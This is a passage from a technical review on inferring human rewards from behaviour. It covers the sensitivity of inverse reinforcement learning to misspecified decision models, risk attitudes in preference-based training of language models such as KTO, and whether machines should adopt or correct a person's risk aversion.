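Most of these lists were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tried a mistake people might plausibly make. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere to avoid the lava. This error alone produced a regret of 0.67.

Some errors cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would take the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because the most harmful errors involve routes that the person had but the robot's list left out.

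## How much does a small error in the decision model matter?

Since no decision model is perfect, learning from behaviour is useful only if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove whether it does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) argue in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that better models of people should lead to better rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. The groups measure errors differently and make different assumptions about which reward functions the learner considers.

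### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by θ, one or more numbers such as how bad a crash is. The true value is θ\*, and $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate under the assumed decision model. They assume that a learner with the correct decision model would find θ\* exactly, so any error in $\tilde\theta$ comes from misspecifying that model.

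Hong and colleagues first show that when actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose θ the learner gets badly wrong. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and generally prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. Her θ is near 0, but she also tends to choose settings in a tiny range ending at 1. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. Because the range is so narrow, her policy hardly differs from the assumed one. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, since the quirk has to coincide with the actions the learner observed.

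Their second result excludes such quirks and gives a guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the squared error in the inferred reward, averaged over the data sets the person might produce. On the right, π\* is her true policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that the assumed model predicts for someone with her true reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under π\* to its probability under $\tilde\pi$, averaged over her actions. It is zero if the two policies match. The outer average is over the states she visits, so errors in states she never visits don't count.

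The constant *c* comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least *c*. The logarithm then has no flat stretches and no second peak. The bound follows because any value of θ at a distance *d* from the best estimate must fit worse by at least *cd*²/2. The true θ\* fits worse than the best estimate by at most the divergence, so *cd*²/2 cannot exceed the divergence when *d* is the distance between them.

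The driver's choice between the main road and the back road meets this condition. Suppose the learner assumes expected value with β = 0.2 and considers crash costs from 0 to 2,000 minutes. At a crash risk of 1%, *c* is (0.2 × 0.01)² × 0.105, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, where 0.105 is the smallest value of *p*(1 − *p*) if *p* is the predicted probability of taking the main road. Here are two drivers who take each road half the time:

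| Driver | True crash cost (minutes) | Inferred cost | Divergence | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the 1% risk as 1.1% | 909 | 1,000 | 0.0041 | 140 | 91 |
| Uses CVaR at α = 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 1,309 | 900 |

The small mistake about the first driver leads to a small error, as Hong and colleagues would expect. But *c* contains the square of the crash risk, so the same divergence allows larger errors when crashes are rarer. The learner also cannot calculate the divergence, because it depends on the driver's true reward and policy. With a crash penalty of 1,000 minutes, the learner's model fits both drivers' choices perfectly.

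Strong log-concavity can fail in simple planning problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6, so someone who goes up could have a low or a high θ. They warn that an engineer who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

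### Tests on grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues first tested the relationship on three 8-by-4 grids. A simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 point or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the value of the goal. For both biases, when the person's policy differed only slightly from the one the learner assumed, the error in the inferred value was also small.

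Underestimating the risk is the closest thing in these tests to an attitude to risk. People who underestimated it headed for the goal more often than people who knew the odds. A learner that assumes they knew the odds can fit this behaviour only by assigning the goal a higher value.

For errors like these, Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

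where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed probabilities for any move. With the grid's five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. If a person thinks moves go wrong 20% of the time instead of 30%, then $\Delta_P$ is 0.2 and the formula allows a divergence of 15,000, compared with 0.36 for the cautious driver. The formula does show that the divergence falls to zero along with the error, but the evidence that it is small in practice comes from the experiments.

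The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. Again, the error was small when the divergence was small, both for simulated players who misjudged the engines and for players who were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained one policy to imitate them. The participants generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gave the learner a series of decision models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the policy trained on human flights. The learner located the pad more accurately as the human policy's share of the mixture increased.

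This is encouraging, but the learner inferred only one number in each test, so it could not offset an error about one preference with an error about another. The researchers also already knew the human policy and moved the mixtures straight towards it. An engineer who improves a decision model without knowing the true policy may fix one bias and leave others that had partly cancelled it.

### When are two reward functions close?

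Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by squared distance. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes no decision, but moves the reward function a long way. Conversely, if all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs moves the function only a short distance, although the person now wants the opposite. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist and leave them to future work.

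Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. Three kinds of change to a reward function leave this ranking the same: rescaling it, moving reward between steps so that discounting cancels the difference, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Their *STARC* distance removes all these differences. For each reward function, they take the version with the smallest sum of squares among those that differ only by the last two kinds of change, and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results.

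The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 if only one of them ranks all policies equal. A small distance guarantees that a machine loses little by acting on the wrong reward function, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The converse also holds, and any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

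EPIC, a popular earlier measure, lacks these properties. It can give a distance close to 1 for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way. Both EPIC and a later measure, DARD, also work poorly when few transitions between states are available for the comparison. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a measure called SRRD for that case. Lazzati and Metelli let the measure depend on the task, defining the error as the loss in whatever the machine will use the reward for, such as planning in a new environment or comparing two policies.

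### Which errors are harmless?

Suppose the learner assumes a decision model *f*, the person follows *g*, and the learner infers a reward function that produces her policy under *f*. Skalse and Abate call *f* robust to *g* within a distance ε if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one, whatever the person wants. (The definition also requires that *f* can produce every policy that *g* can, and that *f* would identify the reward to within ε if it were correct.)

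An error in β passes this test. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. They also prove that it tolerates no other kind of error by this standard. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner observed the person, so a wrong β could still mislead the machine about the commuter once the railway began to hold the connecting train.

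The Boltzmann model tolerates more error if the learner only has to find the best policy. It works whenever the person takes the action with the highest expected return more often than any other, regardless of how often she takes each of the other actions. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error by either standard.

Errors about the *dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, are much more serious. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that any such error can make the learner wrong about which policy is best, but they expected a small error to do little harm. Their 2024 paper shows that it can do a great deal, because however small the error, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

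Their construction also works for the driver. Suppose the risk of a crash on the back road is 1%, but she believes it is 1.1%. The learner assumes that she knows the true risk. She finds the two roads equally good, and the main road has a reward of −30. All of these reward functions explain her behaviour:

| What she wants | Trip without a crash | Trip with a crash | Average at 1.1% | Average at 1% |
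|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short, safe trip | −20 | −929 | −30 | −29 |
| The back road, but no crash | 10,970 | −989,030 | −30 | 970 |
| A crash | −11,030 | 988,970 | −30 | −1,030 |

The learner infers that she would be indifferent between the roads at the true risk. The back road is far better for her than the main road if the second row is correct, and far worse if the third is. The distance is 0.5 in both cases. With larger rewards, a smaller mistake about the risk would have the same effect.

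The distance is also 0.5 for the first row, because she slightly prefers the back road at the true risk while the learner infers that she is indifferent. Yet she would lose less than one minute per trip if the machine chose the main road. The distance can be large when the loss is trivial because STARC measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which here is also less than a minute.

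An error in the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus of 980 points, followed one step later by a penalty of 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.98 the two cancel out, so a person with that discount factor ignores them. At 0.97 the bonus is worth 10 points more than the penalty, and if both amounts were scaled up enough, the difference would outweigh everything else the person wants. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so such errors are likely.

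Their most general result is that no continuous decision model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 under errors that change the policy only slightly. A decision model is continuous if a small enough change in the rewards has only a small effect on the policy. For example, if a commuter takes the direct train on 50.1% of mornings but the figure in the learner's data is 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference. Setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't help, because adding the same large constant to every reward makes the function bigger without affecting any choice.

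This mistake would do little harm to a commuter who is truly close to indifferent. But the choices of a commuter who has a strong preference and chooses erratically would look the same.

### Limiting the possible rewards

The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data under the correct model, whereas all three reward functions in the table fit. Skalse and Abate criticise this assumption because it is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and complain that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds.

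A defender of Hong and colleagues can reply that Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all conceivable reward functions, including implausible ones. Nobody values a trouble-free trip at 10,970 minutes. If the learner knows that a trip without a crash is worth −20, only the first row remains. The learner then infers a crash cost of 1,000 minutes instead of 909, so a 10% error in the risk causes a 10% error in the crash cost.

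Skalse and Abate accept part of this reply. In 2023, they wrote that restricting the possible reward functions hardly changes which errors a model tolerates, but may remove the counterexamples behind their results on discounting and dynamics. For instance, if the person cares about only one transition between states, an error in the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. They add that the true reward function must be among those the learner allows, which is hard to ensure. But an engineer can choose a set that very probably contains it, and the guarantee then holds with that probability.

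The danger from a small error in the decision model depends partly on how flexible the reward function is. If the learner only estimates weights for a few well-chosen features, it can represent few extreme combinations of rewards. A learner that can assign any number to any outcome is close to the case that Skalse and Abate analyse.

Later work has mostly restricted the possible rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the dynamics. The learner chooses which of several environments to observe the expert in, favouring those that reveal the most about weights it is still unsure of. The true reward it loses by acting on its estimate then falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. If the learner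 assumes the wrong β, or the expert makes other mistakes, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

This result avoids the problem with squared distance because it measures what the machine loses by acting on the learned reward. It suggests that the machine will lose little by learning from a cautious expert who gives up little expected reward, but could lose much more if the expert gives up a lot. The result assumes known dynamics, so it does not rebut Skalse and Abate's result about errors in the dynamics.

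*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) does allow for such errors, in a learner that cannot fully observe the state and has to estimate it using inexact dynamics. For a reward function with a fixed set of parameters, the resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the average estimation error, so reducing that error to a quarter halves the bias. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a bound on the reward error that includes the error in the estimated policy multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.98. Like Hong and colleagues, it uses a squared distance, so it does not guarantee that the policies are ranked correctly.

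Other work avoids relying on an assumed decision model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inference is brittle. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Like the method of Shah and colleagues, this relies on people behaving similarly across tasks. For imitation, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far the learner's behaviour can be from the expert's, even when no reward function fits exactly. It treats recovering the reward as a separate question.

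### What does this imply for attitudes to risk?

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Skalse and Abate analyse attitudes to risk, so we have to infer how their theorems apply to cautious people. The theorems are easiest to apply to someone who distorts probabilities in a fixed way. A driver who treats a 1% risk as 1.1%, whatever the outcome, makes the same choices as one who believes the risk is 1.1%. A learner that assumes she uses the true probabilities is therefore wrong about the dynamics behind her choices. The bound by Hong and colleagues and the impossibility result by Skalse and Abate should then both apply, each under its own assumptions.

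CPT and CVaR distort an outcome's probability according to how good or bad the outcome is. A driver who uses CVaR at α = 0.1 overweights a 1% chance of a crash but ignores a 1% chance of an unusually quick trip. Under CPT, a 1% chance counts as 4.0% for a loss but 5.5% for a gain. So no single set of false probabilities would make an expected-value learner's model of the driver correct for every reward function she might have.

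The proof about dynamics also assumes that the person cares only about averages, so moving reward between the outcomes of an action does not affect her. It does affect a cautious person, because it changes how bad the worst outcomes are. If the driver believed the risk was 1.1% and used CVaR at α = 0.1, the back road would score −120, −99,030 and −11,030 under the three reward functions in the table, instead of −30 under each. The proof therefore doesn't carry over directly to cautious people, and whether inference about them is safe would need a separate analysis.

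The 2023 theorem about finding the best policy applies more directly. It requires the person to choose the action with the highest expected return most often, and a cautious commuter who takes the direct train nine mornings in ten doesn't meet that requirement. If her choices depend only on her current situation, then a Boltzmann learner based on expected return is not guaranteed to find even the best policy for people like her. The theorem does not show how often the learner would fail or how serious the failures would be.

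In the driver example, where the crash cost is the only unknown, slightly misjudging how cautious she is causes only a small error. If she uses CVaR at α = 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.11, it infers a crash cost of 110 minutes instead of 100, whereas it would infer 1,000 by assuming expected value. Chan and colleagues' simulations of learners that assumed the right bias but the wrong strength suggest the same.

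## What do language models and their training assume about human choice?

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on people's choices between answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and marks the better one. In the standard method, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, engineers use maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model to fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, to many such choices. They then train the language model to give answers with a high average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, has no separate reward model but still assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

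That account treats all annotators alike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an extension that gives each annotator a separate β, but β only measures how closely that annotator's choices follow the scores. A consistently cautious annotator could have a high β, and the scores would reflect her caution.

### Where risk enters

An annotator's attitude to risk matters when she can't tell whether an answer is right, but it hardly matters when she compares two birthday poems, because she can see which she likes better.

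Suppose a person asks about the dose of a medicine and gets two answers, one that confidently gives a dose and one that admits to not knowing. She thinks the confident answer is 90% likely to be right, and she finds the two answers equally good. If the admission is worth 0 to her and a right answer is worth 1, an expected-value learner infers that a wrong answer is worth −9, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. But if she judges answers by CVaR at α = 0.2, she counts only the worst 20% of outcomes. Half of those are errors, so a wrong answer is worth only −1, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

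A standard reward model gives the text a single score without making this calculation. It has no separate term for the chance that the text is wrong, so here it would score the confident answer at 0. It might then give the same low score to similar answers that are certainly right.

In practice the error often goes the other way. According to *Epistemic Traps* (2026), reward models often score polished, confident answers higher even when they are false. The scores do not show why, because annotators who missed the errors would have made the same choices as annotators who suspected them but gave the risk little weight.

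Actions also carry risk when a language model works as an agent, for example by editing files or trading shares, because the same action can turn out well or badly. To learn an annotator's attitude to that risk, engineers would have to ask her about actions whose results are still uncertain, as Tung and colleagues did with their simulated users.

Researchers have begun to add risk measures to preference training. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) cites several examples, including a risk-aware version of DPO and algorithms that combine CVaR with human feedback. But a method that makes the policy cautious without modelling the annotators' own caution may count that caution twice.

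### Judging the result or the decision

The same comparisons can also imply different rewards depending on whether people judge outcomes or the quality of decisions. The usual model assumes people compare clips by total reward, while Knox and colleagues assume they compare them by regret, the expected return lost through the decisions in each clip. In their example, a safe action earns 0 points and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The risky action has the higher expected return only if the prize is above 10 points.

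Someone who judges clips by their summed reward prefers the win to the safe action, and the safe action to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Her preferences therefore do not show whether the gamble is worth taking, and only the frequency of her mistakes could. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, she would wrongly prefer the safe clip to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize is 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is 11.

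Someone who judges by regret and knows the prize is 11 considers the gamble a good decision however it ends, so she prefers even the losing clip to the safe one. From this preference, a learner that assumes she judges by regret correctly infers that the prize is above 10, while a learner that assumes she judges by summed reward wrongly infers that losing 10 points is better than losing nothing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake, in which the learner mistakes a measure of how good a decision was for the reward itself.

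A cautious person may prefer the safe clip even if the prize is 11, and the regret learner will then wrongly infer that the prize is below 10.

The two models can also make different predictions when no chance is involved. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the crash has not happened yet. Regret also depends on where each clip starts and ends, so the regret model predicts a preference for the escape.

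Knox and colleagues tested both models, summed reward and regret, on 1,812 comparisons from 50 online workers. The workers first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. They then compared pairs of short clips. Summed reward had a prediction error of 0.62 and regret had 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Roughly, summed reward gave the worker's actual answer a probability of 54% and regret gave it 57%, so both models left much unexplained.

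The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons to train on, the learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than the learner that assumed summed reward. With about 180 or more, both always found one. Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward learner, which did worse than moving at random when those comparisons were left out.

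The two models often agree when people compare chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues show that they agree when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt usually meet these conditions, but two halves of an agent's unfinished task do not.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a training method around prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not need comparisons, only a label on each answer that marks it as desirable or undesirable. The reward $r$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much more likely the trained model $\pi_\theta$ is to give it than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

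$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The method then gives the answer a value $v$:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The loss is the average of λ − $v$, where λ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the label. Training reduces this loss by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

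The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the trained model's own answers, and it measures how far that model has drifted from the original. If training raises the reward of good answers in a crude way that also changes everything else, $z_0$ rises too and the value does not improve. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

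The logistic function provides diminishing sensitivity. Suppose β is 0.5 and $z_0$ stays at 0. The first time training makes a good answer 7.4 times as likely, its value rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The next 7.4-fold increase adds 0.15, and the fifth adds only 0.01.

KTO takes the reference point and diminishing sensitivity from prospect theory, but not the original value formula, which made training numerically unstable. It also leaves out probability weighting, which Ethayarajh and colleagues argue is not relevant because people don't see the full range of answers a language model might give. But people can weight their own beliefs about what is likely, as the annotator who doubts the dose may do. Loss aversion is optional, and by default $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both equal 1, so good and bad answers count equally.

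The method worked well. It matched or beat DPO on language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers and KTO still did better than DPO. They also changed parts of the method and measured the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

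| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a value function that is concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a risk-neutral (straight-line) value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers counting twice as much as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with good answers counting twice as much as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |

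The shape of the value function can explain why the risk-neutral version collapsed, without assuming that language models learn better when their training reflects human attitudes to risk. With a straight-line value function, training can always reduce the loss further by making a bad answer even less likely, so a few answers can dominate. The logistic function levels off, and Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that answers with extreme rewards then have almost no effect on training. They point out that this helps with mislabelled answers, although it can also keep the model from learning from hard examples that it needs.

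The results for loss aversion count against the psychological explanation. Tversky and Kahneman's students gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. The closest KTO setting in the table gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by 22 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones or up to 1.5 times as much, though they suggest that giving bad answers more weight may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. They choose β, which they call the degree of risk aversion, partly according to how good the original model is. None of these settings comes from measuring the people who labelled the answers.

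KTO's lead over DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when another language model did, a result that fits the psychological explanation better. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be because two reward functions can predict the same preferences between answers while implying different values in prospect theory. However, the comparison does not show which part of KTO people were responding to. KTO's success is good evidence that its loss function is useful, but it is little evidence of how people treat risk.

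Later users of KTO have valued it mainly for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains models to be factually accurate, notes that the method needs only simple labels and works with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapt the idea to simulated control tasks. They connect the weights on safe and unsafe behaviour to loss aversion, but set those weights using the number of examples of each.

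### How language models predict people's choices

A trained language model also has to predict what people will do, for instance when it advises them or stands in for them in a survey. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five language models to predict which gamble a participant would choose in 9,831 of the problems that Peterson and colleagues had given to online workers.

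When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, and they departed from that rule on about 3% of the problems. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, its predictions correlated less with both the rule (0.28) and people's choices (0.48). GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities when it answered without reasoning.

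The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 does not measure risk aversion, because people choose erratically as well as cautiously, and because the human data were the shares of people who picked each gamble, whereas GPT-4o gave a single answer to each problem. Still, the result shows that these language models made much the same assumption as most reward learning.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone wants from what they choose. They described 47 choices between sets of sweets and asked which choices suggested a stronger liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes rational choice, and at 0.97 with people's rankings. People therefore also tend to interpret others as rational, even though they often choose differently themselves. This could make the mistake harder to notice, since a user may be convinced by a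 language model's explanation of someone's behaviour if she would have given the same one. The choices involved no gambles, so the test does not show how language models interpret caution.

### Newer models

Recent studies have mostly examined which gambles language models choose, rather than which gambles they predict people will choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The correlation with an expected-value maximiser's choices was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for more conversational models, and 0.14 for people. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for much of the difference between the two groups of models.

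The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). Nine models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even-chance gamble worth ten tokens on average, either for themselves or for a person whose preferences they had to estimate. Five of the nine were more cautious when choosing for the person. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens for itself but 7.8 for a person, and Claude Opus 5 at 9.1 and 8.0. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued even-chance gambles at about 80% of their expected value, so 7.8 and 8.0 are plausible estimates for at least some people.

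The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the person much as they treated themselves, at or near risk neutrality. When each token was worth ten dollars to the person, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Only some newer models, therefore, still treat people as expected-value maximisers. Mikaelson and colleagues did not compare the estimates with real people's choices. They also used only even odds, so they could not test whether the models treat people as overweighting rare events.

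Researchers disagree about whether language models' own choices are becoming risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues found a clear trend towards risk neutrality in OpenAI's full-size models. GPT-4.1 valued a similar gamble at 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, the risk-neutral value on their scale. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found instead that answers to questions about preferences become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was risk-averse. The size of the stakes may explain part of the disagreement. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from 10 dollars to 10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to valuing the gamble about 8% below its average, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% below to 24% below.

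Language models can also adjust to a description of the user. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), three models gave higher risk scores to young and wealthy investors, and lower ones to people who had never invested. Such adjustments can be inaccurate. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with those of real respondents. For people in Nanjing and Hong Kong, the models made larger errors in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. A description also gives little information about how a person differs from others of the same age and wealth. A cautious young investor may get advice that suits a typical young investor, unless the model also learns from her choices.

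## Should a machine adopt a person's risk aversion or correct for it?

Once a machine has separated a person's values from her attitude to risk, someone has to decide whether it should act on both or only on her values. If it acts on both, it will make the same choices about gambles that she would. If it acts only on her values, it will sometimes take a risk for her that she would have turned down. The decision depends on whether her caution is a mistake, and philosophers and economists disagree about which kinds of caution are mistakes.

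### Caution that comes from the outcomes

Few dispute that a machine should adopt caution that comes from diminishing utility. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a person who prefers a certain £100 to an even chance of £300 because the first £100 does more for her than the next £200 would. A machine that took the gamble for her would be acting on a wrong estimate of how much the money matters to her.

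Thoma calls any caution beyond this *pure* risk aversion. Someone who values every pound equally and still takes the £100 is purely risk-averse. If utility measures how much a person values each outcome, pure risk aversion violates expected utility theory. Many economists instead define utility as whatever numbers reproduce a person's choices, and then a concave utility curve can represent both kinds of caution.

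Thoma points out that designers of artificial agents usually adopt the first meaning and treat an agent's reward as a measure of success. But a learner that fits a utility curve to a person's gambles gets numbers with the second meaning. An engineer who uses them as a measure of success may keep more of that person's caution than intended.

To isolate the caution that comes from how a person values the outcomes, we have to measure that value without gambles. Health economists do this with the *time trade-off*. If every year counts equally, a person who considers ten years with arthritis as good as seven healthy years gives arthritis a value of 0.7, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

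### Reading answers with one theory and advising with another

Health economists also use the *standard gamble*. An interviewer asks a patient with arthritis to imagine an operation that would either cure her or kill her, and to name the lowest chance of a cure at which she would agree to it. If she says 90%, arthritis has a utility of 0.90 under expected utility.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, object to using expected utility both to interpret people's answers and to advise them. Expected utility may be the right theory for giving advice, but it describes people's answers badly, so the paper uses prospect theory to interpret the answers and expected utility to give the advice.

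Their method treats probability weighting and loss aversion as biases. It also needs a reference point, and the natural one is the patient's arthritis, because that is the option the interviewer holds fixed. If arthritis has utility *U*, a cure is a gain of 1 − *U* and death is a loss of *U*. When she is indifferent at a probability *p* of a cure, the two balance:

$$w^+(p)\,(1-U) = \lambda\, w^-(1-p)\,U \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\, w^-(1-p)}$$

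With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the loss aversion λ is 2.25, and the weights are 0.712 for the 90% chance of a cure and 0.170 for the 10% chance of death. *U* is therefore 0.712/(0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. A machine that used this number would recommend a real operation with a 70% chance of success, although the patient said she would need 90%.

In one experiment, people's answers implied different utilities depending on whether they named a probability or a sure outcome. Under expected utility, the two sets of utilities should match, and the correction removed the discrepancy.

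Later tests gave less clear results. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, had 45 healthy people value six states of rheumatoid arthritis by both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. The corrected standard gamble utilities depended on the reference point. An answer of 90% is corrected to 0.65 if the reference point is arthritis, 0.71 if it is death, and 0.83 if it is full health. Death as the reference point gave the best agreement with the time trade-offs. Van Osch and colleagues nevertheless prefer to use arthritis, which gave lower values, because they think time trade-offs are also too high. They argue that people dislike giving up years of life and so trade too few. They may be right, but then agreement between the two methods cannot show which correction is best.

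Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, improved on this by measuring each person's own probability weighting and loss aversion. Before correction, 97 students gave the mildest of three health states an average value of 0.75 by the standard gamble and 0.665 by the time trade-off. After correction, the averages were 0.506 and 0.492, and the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the states. But the corrected values look low, since the official Dutch value for the same mild state is 0.876. Lipman and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on their values.

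The students also differed a lot. Their median loss aversion was 2, but the middle half ranged from 1 (no loss aversion) to 3.52. If we keep the same weighting functions, the arthritis patient's answer implies a utility of 0.81 with a loss aversion of 1 and 0.54 with 3.52. A machine that corrects everyone with the standard estimate will therefore misestimate many people's utilities.

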